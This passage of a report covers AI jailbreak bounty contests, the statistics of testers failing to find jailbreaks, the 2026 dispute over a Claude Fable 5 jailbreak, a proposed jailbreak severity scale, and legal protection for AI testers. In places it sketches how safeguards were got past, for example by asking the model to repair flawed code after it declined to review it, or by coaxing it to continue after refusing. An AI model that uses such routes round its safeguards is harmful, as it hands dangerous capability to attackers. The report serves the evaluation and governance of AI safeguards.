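| Probe and classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

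The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the latest system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the version it described in early 2025. Wrong refusals have also become rare, at about one in 2,000 ordinary queries.

That average includes many people who never ask about science, and biologists have harmless questions blocked much more often than other users. When Anthropic retrained an earlier classifier on variations of attacks that testers had reported, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless questions the classifier blocked in a set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

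The evidence that each design is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the latest system were as easy to break per query as the oldest one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries, and about a 32% chance of finding no universal one. If the same were true of the exchange classifier, the chance of finding two or fewer serious jailbreaks would have been about 21%.

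Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two designs. It gave testers practice questions with their marking schemes, replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money towards the most universal attacks. Most of these changes should have helped or motivated testers, so the low numbers are a little more impressive than they look. But the changes also make it harder to attribute the difference to the classifiers alone.

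### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI announced its first biology bounty two months after Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT‑5 that September and added the condition that the attack must not trigger moderation.

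| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

In April 2026, OpenAI halved the number of questions and no longer listed the separate prize for using several prompts. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward, including for the GPT-5.5 round, which still had 18 days to run. It gave no reason for the increase. Testers may have found the old prize too small for the work, or perhaps nobody had won it, or a more capable model may have made a jailbreak more dangerous.

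In its first three rounds, OpenAI set a narrower target than Anthropic. It asked for a single prompt that worked on every question in a new conversation, while Anthropic accepts a general method that the tester adapts to each question. OpenAI's version is easier to verify, because staff can paste in the prompt and check whether it works. But attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one prompt, so if nobody won OpenAI's top prize, that would be little evidence that the safeguards could stop someone who used ten.

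The prize in those rounds also went only to the first winner. A tester who suspected someone else was ahead had a reason to give up, and one who found a second jailbreak could receive only a discretionary award. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, which gives people a reason to keep looking after the first success.

OpenAI didn't announce how many people took part, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won. The bounties may well have helped the company improve its safeguards, but without this information outsiders can't use the bounties to judge how strong the safeguards are.

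### What a null result supports

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the true success rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the testers to have missed one by chance. A standard calculation shows how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose testers succeed at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of no success in *T* hours is then

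*e*^(−*rT*)

The 95% upper bound on the rate *r* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving *e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *rT* = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The bound for the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's first contest is 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. If people spent 50,000 hours attacking the released system, that rate would produce about 50 successes. The figure would be about 32 if the contest took 4,720 hours, the central estimate. The contest can't rule out totals this high, but they are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower or even zero.

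The public demonstration fits this reading. At one success per 1,000 hours, its 3,700 hours would have produced between three and four universal jailbreaks, but testers found one, or two with the borderline case. The demonstration used different classifiers and questions, so it doesn't directly check the first result. It does show that a null result over thousands of hours can soon be followed by a success on a similar system.

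The failure to find a universal jailbreak in the latest classifiers is weaker evidence of their security than it was for the prototype, because people have attacked them for less time. Anthropic estimates that testers spent 1,736 hours without finding one, which gives an upper bound of about one success per 580 hours. The company's confidence in the new system must therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as automated tests and its record with earlier versions.

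### Why attackers' hours are not like testers' hours

The rule of three assumes that every hour is equally likely to bring a success, whoever is working and however long they have been at it, but this isn't true of jailbreaking. The winners of the public demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, while the active testers in the first contest averaged about 26 hours each, even at the central estimate. Many of those testers may have stopped before they had learned enough to succeed. If 47 people had worked for 100 hours each, the total would have been about the same, but the contest might have ended differently.

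Testers' skill varies even more. Bounty participants sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI's six-hour success against the Opus 4 safeguards is a similar case. At one success per 1,000 hours, a six-hour test would succeed about 0.6% of the time, so FAR.AI's testers were probably much better than average, or the safeguards were weaker than the first contest suggested.

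Counting people can therefore be more informative than counting hours. If none of 183 testers succeeds, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/183, meaning that up to about 1.6% of similar people making a similar effort could succeed. Among 10,000 such attackers, that would still allow about 160 successes. The bound also assumes that attackers resemble the people Anthropic invited, whom it had selected partly for their ethics.

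Real attackers have some disadvantages. They have no grader to tell them which answers are right, and Anthropic points out that they would have to test the instructions by trying to follow them. They also risk losing their accounts, and Anthropic can change its classifiers as soon as it notices a new method, which it deliberately did not do during the demonstration.

Attackers don't have to stop when a contest ends, and they can choose their own questions. In the first contest, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest, so the result depended heavily on which ten questions Anthropic picked. If one attacker publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of others can also use it without spending hours finding their own. AI agents that search for jailbreaks automatically make human hours an even worse measure of a safeguard's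 strength.

Anthropic did not treat its results as proof that the safeguards were unbreakable. In its May 2025 report, it expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in five to ten. This is more useful than saying that nobody broke the safeguards, because it accounts for both how often people find jailbreaks and how quickly the company can respond. However, it was a forecast, and the contests measured only how often people find jailbreaks.

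### Errors in grading

An automatic grader can pass answers it should fail. In the first contest, Anthropic found that the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme rather than weaknesses in the classifiers. Some answers picked up points simply by being very long. Others contained the right technical terms but not the instructions someone would need. Anthropic's staff reviewed examples by hand and judged them much less useful than the unguarded model's answers.

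The opposite error also occurred during the public demonstration, when the grader, itself an AI model, refused to mark about 1% of submissions because of their content. On the fourth question, it refused 10%. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. Most participants resubmitted, and the company re-marked the work of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. An error rate of 0.26% is low, but a single wrong mark could be the difference between reporting no universal jailbreaks and reporting one.

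The pass mark also matters. In the demonstration, it ranged from about 42% of the unguarded model's average score on one question to 91% on another. On seven of the eight questions, the winning answers scored well below the unguarded average. The jailbreaks may have made the model less capable, but Anthropic thinks the main reason was probably that people moved on as soon as they passed. The contest gave them no reason to find out how much more they could get from the model. In later rounds, Anthropic added 5% to the reward for each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

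### Whether the prizes attract the best testers

A null result means little if the people most able to break the system stayed away. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its top reward of $26,000 worked out to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. That is good pay if the tester is certain to succeed, but across all participants, the first contest paid about $20 an hour for jailbreak reports, and the public demonstration about $15.

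Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might also get more for it elsewhere. Anthropic recognised that this would make its bounty much less valuable. It hired firms to watch for black markets in jailbreaks, and said it might raise its rewards if prices there were higher or too few testers took part. Its top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $45,000 by February 2026. The increase should attract more skilled people, but the early null results came from the contests with the smallest prizes.

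Free access can also attract people who are not interested in the prize. Anthropic noticed that some accounts might be using the test model for other purposes, so it counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the classifiers. Counting every query would have overstated the amount of testing.

### Passing the questions and causing harm

A jailbreak that wins the contest may still do little to help someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. It divided them into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model and a working jailbreak that an expert had developed.

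Biosecurity specialists marked the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others, while the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the one with only the internet. The jailbreak got the model to answer, but apparently not well enough to help much. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical problems and was given an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally weak.

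Later measurements support that warning. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. One jailbreak technique reduced this to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but another reduced it only to 49%. Anthropic concluded that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model's abilities less.

A contest can also understate the danger, because an attacker may not need answers to every question. If a project had ten steps and a jailbreak worked on each with a probability of 60%, the chance of getting help with all ten would be 0.6%. But the attacker would get help with six steps on average, and could look for the rest in textbooks or ask another model. Anthropic accepts that someone might get a useful plan from one short conversation and then carry it out alone. A contest for universal jailbreaks would count that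 conversation as a partial success at most.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers from May 2025 until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The standing bounty was open for almost all of that time, but its participants attacked a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on.

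## Grading a jailbreak: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A contest for universal jailbreaks gives a yes-or-no result, but most jailbreaks get only some of the answers that a model's safeguards should block, so someone has to decide how serious each one is. Companies rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no accepted equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one affecting Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered it minor, while the government treated it as a threat to national security, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

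### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable for general use and gave the less guarded Mythos to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

ITPro reported that outside testers in a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Specialist testing organisations then also failed to find one. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is still compatible with a rate as high as one success about every 330 hours. In the report it published with the model, Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

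CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic continued to state that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently considered this one narrower.

Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. This makes "jailbreak" harder to define, because someone can get past the classifiers and obtain only an answer that Anthropic would have allowed if it could reliably tell such requests from dangerous ones.

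### Pliny's claim and 0DIN's count

Shortly after the release, an AI jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny had posted screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and had not disabled the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which might explain this. The rest, it said, contained general information that was already public. It is sensible to judge a jailbreak by whether its answers would help someone do serious harm, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and Pliny had chosen which answers to show.

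Mozilla's 0DIN programme runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reported that 130 of these jailbreaks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 against its successor, Opus 4.8, but only 11 against Fable.

0DIN lost access to Fable before it finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also sells this kind of testing, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise that even a well-guarded model fails. The drop from 91 to 11 is large enough to suggest a real improvement against old techniques. It shows less about new ones, because a developer can train its safeguards on jailbreaks already in circulation. Hall doesn't state what the 11 jailbreaks obtained, and a simple count treats a trivial jailbreak the same as one that produces a working attack.

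Hall blamed Pliny's post for the government's action against Fable. Anthropic and administration officials both trace the action to a different jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

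The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

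Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts. Both could be describing the same code, since one way to test a fix is to try the original attack on it.

Moussouris didn't think the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders need a model to repair flaws and check that the repairs work, and she told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She expected any attempt to prevent it to make the model worse for defenders. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn points out that an attacker could therefore use the same process to learn where a program is weak.

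Her opinion deserves weight because she is experienced and had read the report, which apparently no other outside expert had done. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and by the time she published her assessment she had joined a campaign against the government's decision.

Anthropic also ran the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used known and planted flaws. The published comparison doesn't show whether the technique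 would have led Fable to difficult flaws that only a Mythos model could find.

### The government's reasons

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

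In his letter, which Reuters had seen, Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. The company understood that the government had heard of one possible jailbreak, and so far had received only verbal evidence of it.

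Officials described a much more serious jailbreak. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities through Fable. A White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified, according to an Atlantic article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Anthropic argued in calls with the White House that other models could easily do the same, but did not persuade the officials, according to Fortune (2026).

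The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given no details in their first call and had wanted the model offline within 90 minutes.

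In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand.

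The administration has not published that evaluation. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick had restricted all foreign nationals, although the rule he relied on concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. It also noted that he had not explained which military uses the models made possible. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from the company or from a reviewer it chose. If the classified details include a successful attack on a harder target, the government's alarm would be much easier to understand.

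Many security professionals sided with Anthropic without having read Amazon's report. About 100 signed an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, calling for an end to the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers.

### The return of Fable 5

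On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls after what Fox Business described as a national security review (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned on 1 July.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't cover other techniques that might get the same result.

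Moussouris was partly right about the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic blocked the technique with a new classifier, but the classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Under this list, repairing simple or already identified flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low risk. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained was therefore work that Anthropic would prefer to allow, although the company had blocked the technique while negotiating the model's return. Anthropic wrote the list after the dispute, so it can't show whether the government had reason to worry in June.

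Anthropic lists bug bounty hunting among the high-risk activities it expects Fable to refuse until the company can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common way to grade jailbreaks. Developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. Both need one because jailbreaks will keep appearing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

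Anthropic then published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What graders consider | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or makes experts much faster |
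| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

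The four scores add up to a provisional level. Graders may raise this level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the grade is CJS-0.

The grade therefore depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to it would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

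That is a reasonable way to measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing dangers, but it means a grade can fall without anyone fixing anything. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-guarded model become less severe on this scale, even though attackers have more help than before.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. If officials were right that it unlocked Mythos's full abilities, its score for capability gain would be at or near the maximum. A shared scale would have made it obvious that capability gain was the main disagreement. Someone would still have had to test the technique on difficult targets and share the results with both sides to resolve it.

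### Two invented cases

Suppose someone posts a short prompt online that makes a model list common flaws in a website's code. The prompt works on the first try for almost any site, but free scanners find most of the same flaws. In a second case, a research firm spends four months developing a method that makes a model write a working attack on one widely used program. An expert needs about 20 tries to make the method work, and the firm tells only the model's developer.

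| Axis | Public prompt | Private method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or low | Highest |
| Breadth | High | Zero or low |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Low |
| Discoverability | Highest | Zero |

A small difference of opinion on one axis can change the grade a great deal. One judge might give the public prompt zero for capability gain because the scanners already find such flaws, which would make the grade CJS-0. Another might give it a low score above zero because the model also finds a few flaws the scanners miss. The high scores on the other three axes would then count, and could take the total far above the bottom of the scale.

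The private method scores highly only for capability gain, so its provisional level might be modest. One judge might raise it because so many people use the program, while another might leave it unchanged because the developer has time to respond before anyone else learns of the method. They could also disagree about breadth, because a jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability gets zero, but this one might work on other flaws in the same program. Someone would have to test that. The 20 tries are an obstacle to a person working by hand but hardly slow down an AI agent that can repeat them automatically.

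The discoverability score depends on the firm keeping the method secret. If an employee leaked it, the score would rise from zero to the maximum at once, even though the model had not changed. Graders would have to reassess old cases as well as grade new ones, and they might not learn of a leak until attackers had used the method.

### Criticism and rival proposals

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, considers the four axes a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. Many used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws on CVSS.

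The CJS scale has a similar gap because it leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Anthropic can't know how every customer has set up the model, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own setup. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since few did with CVSS.

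Another objection is that the companies drafting the scale would be grading their own models. A developer that wants to keep a product on sale has a reason to find that other models can do the same thing, which alone can lower the grade to CJS-0. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so the companies would have less control if the work moved there, but they would still have some influence.

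CNAS published a rival proposal four days before Anthropic announced its own. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity. They would grade it on universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting answers are) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in the CJS scale, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange or lasts through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This partly covers the context that Resilient Cyber finds missing.

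Government graders would have no product to sell, but they could be biased in other ways. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kahn writes that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have worsened the conflict. In June, a grade from either side would have done little to persuade the other. An arrangement that both had accepted beforehand, with reviewers who could see the classified evidence, would have had a better chance of persuading them.

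Neither proposal specifies how severe a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. CNAS recommends stronger responses to higher risks, ranging from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Most jailbreaks will fall well below that class, and the draft sets no deadlines for dealing with them.

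### Adoption and the HackerOne programme

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft. No other developer or government appears to have announced using it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the scale, but that doesn't commit them to adopting it. In its report on a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to the framework.

When Fable returned, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) directed researchers to it. Anthropic invited them to submit jailbreaks for review and said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its announcement didn't mention payment, so the programme may be closer to a vulnerability disclosure policy than to a bounty.

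Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports the programme has received or what grades it gave them. It could use those reports to test the scale by having several outside reviewers grade the same jailbreaks separately, then measuring how often they agreed and which axis they disagreed on most.

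## Legal protection for people who test AI models

To find a jailbreak, a tester usually has to attempt something that the AI company's terms of service forbid. A bounty programme permits this within its scope, but the company can suspend the account of a tester who goes beyond it, and might go to court. Several testers are known to have lost accounts, but there is little sign of AI companies suing people who test their models in good faith. Even so, a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may drop a project rather than risk being sued.

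### What a tester risks

Account suspension is the best-documented risk. By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can check only a few cases. In one, Midjourney banned Reid Southen, the artist who reported that its image generator plagiarised. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees.

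The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes another case. Researchers comparing jailbreaks left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main study, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

An AI company could sue a researcher on several grounds. It might claim breach of contract, since users accept its terms when they open an account. It might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which covers anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Or it might use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works.

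AI testers fear these claims, but few cases are documented. Although researchers who study conventional software have faced CFAA claims, Longpre and colleagues cite no AI company that sued a good-faith tester. Their closest example is OpenAI's allegation in February 2024 that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT. OpenAI made the allegation while asking a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright infringement suit against it.

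Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone knowingly infringed someone else's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". The warning was aimed at infringers, but it could also apply to researchers, who have to try to make an image generator infringe copyright to find out whether it will.

Longpre and colleagues report that fear can also lead researchers to try milder attacks, test text instead of more provocative images, or share findings only with close contacts. This is plausible, but their evidence is anecdotal.

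### The two safe harbours proposed in 2024

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account suspensions. Researchers need both, because they can't work without an account even if the company has promised not to sue them.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

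Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests. Both promises would cover research on security flaws and on every kind of answer the company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or misinformation. In return, researchers would follow much the same rules as in an ordinary bug bounty.

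The paper's appendix sketches how a company could decide which accounts to protect. Researchers register a project in advance, giving their name, institution, account key, timetable and the forbidden subjects they plan to test. If the company later flags an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account as usual if they don't find one. If they do, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the flagged prompts match the plan and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.

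A company that still has doubts can suspend the account, but it must then contact the researcher's institution and explain why. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

Staff could consult a registration instead of guessing someone's intentions from the prompts alone. But checking institutional affiliation favours people with academic jobs. The paper's proposal also covers some non-profit research groups, but Southen, its main named example of an unfair suspension, signed the paper without listing an affiliation and might not have qualified.

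Few of the seven developers whose policies Longpre and colleagues reviewed in early 2024 offered anything close to this.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Gave users some reason for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No |
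| Cohere | No formal promise, but allowed adversarial testing if testers reported harmful answers | No | No |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. So researchers can sometimes get better terms by asking, although Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording left the limits unclear. An appeals process alone guaranteed researchers little protection. Midjourney had one, but they knew of more suspensions there than at any other company.

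### Who decides what counts as good faith

Meta and Anthropic protected security researchers who acted in good faith, but in their policies both companies reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that companies remove this kind of clause.

The clause gives testers little to rely on. They need to know before they start whether the company will protect them, but the company decides after seeing the results, which may embarrass it. If a court applies a published standard instead, testers can make a reasonable guess at the outcome, and the company has to support its accusation with evidence.

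Companies have some reason to want discretion. They can see the account's logs, they may have to act within minutes, and no definition will cover every form of abuse. These reasons justify letting a company suspend an account while it investigates, but not giving it the final say on whether it may sue.

Protection also depends on how good faith is defined. The US Justice Department's definition requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same wording in its safe harbour policy but adds that researchers must avoid harming IBM itself. IBM may mean damage to its computers, but a company could argue that an embarrassing discovery harmed its reputation, and a tester could not rule out that claim in advance.

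### What the laboratories promise now

In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from the university research institute Stanford HAI, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. It noted that companies' policies did not even let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. Since then, the companies have opened more programmes that give testers permission to test their models, but have done less for people outside those programmes.

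Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy covers conventional security flaws. As quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* in January 2026, it requires researchers to test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists". This rule is sensible for a database leak, where one exposed record is enough proof, but it would suit universal jailbreaks badly, because a tester can prove that a jailbreak is universal only by getting answers to many forbidden questions.

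Anthropic handles those jailbreaks through its separate model safety bounty. It says use of the test copy "must be limited to performing authorized red-teaming activities". The invitation gives participants permission to attack that copy, although Anthropic's public description of the programme contains no explicit promise not to sue. A participant who tried the same jailbreak from an ordinary account would have a weaker claim to permission.

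The description also says Anthropic will judge whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". This is less worrying than the clause on good faith, because it determines whether testers get paid, not whether they could be sued.

OpenAI gives a legal safe harbour to testers who follow its bug bounty's rules, but it is less clear where uninvited jailbreakers stand. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether someone may still try one on an ordinary account, or what would happen to the account if they did.

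### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

A standard promise would save testers from interpreting each company's wording. HackerOne (2026) introduced one in January, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that do so agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to exempt it from some restrictions in their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

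HackerOne's older promise for ordinary security research, introduced in 2022, remains separate. According to *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its clients, the AI version covers "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues". Safety bypasses are also called jailbreaks, and most company safe harbours did not cover them in 2024.

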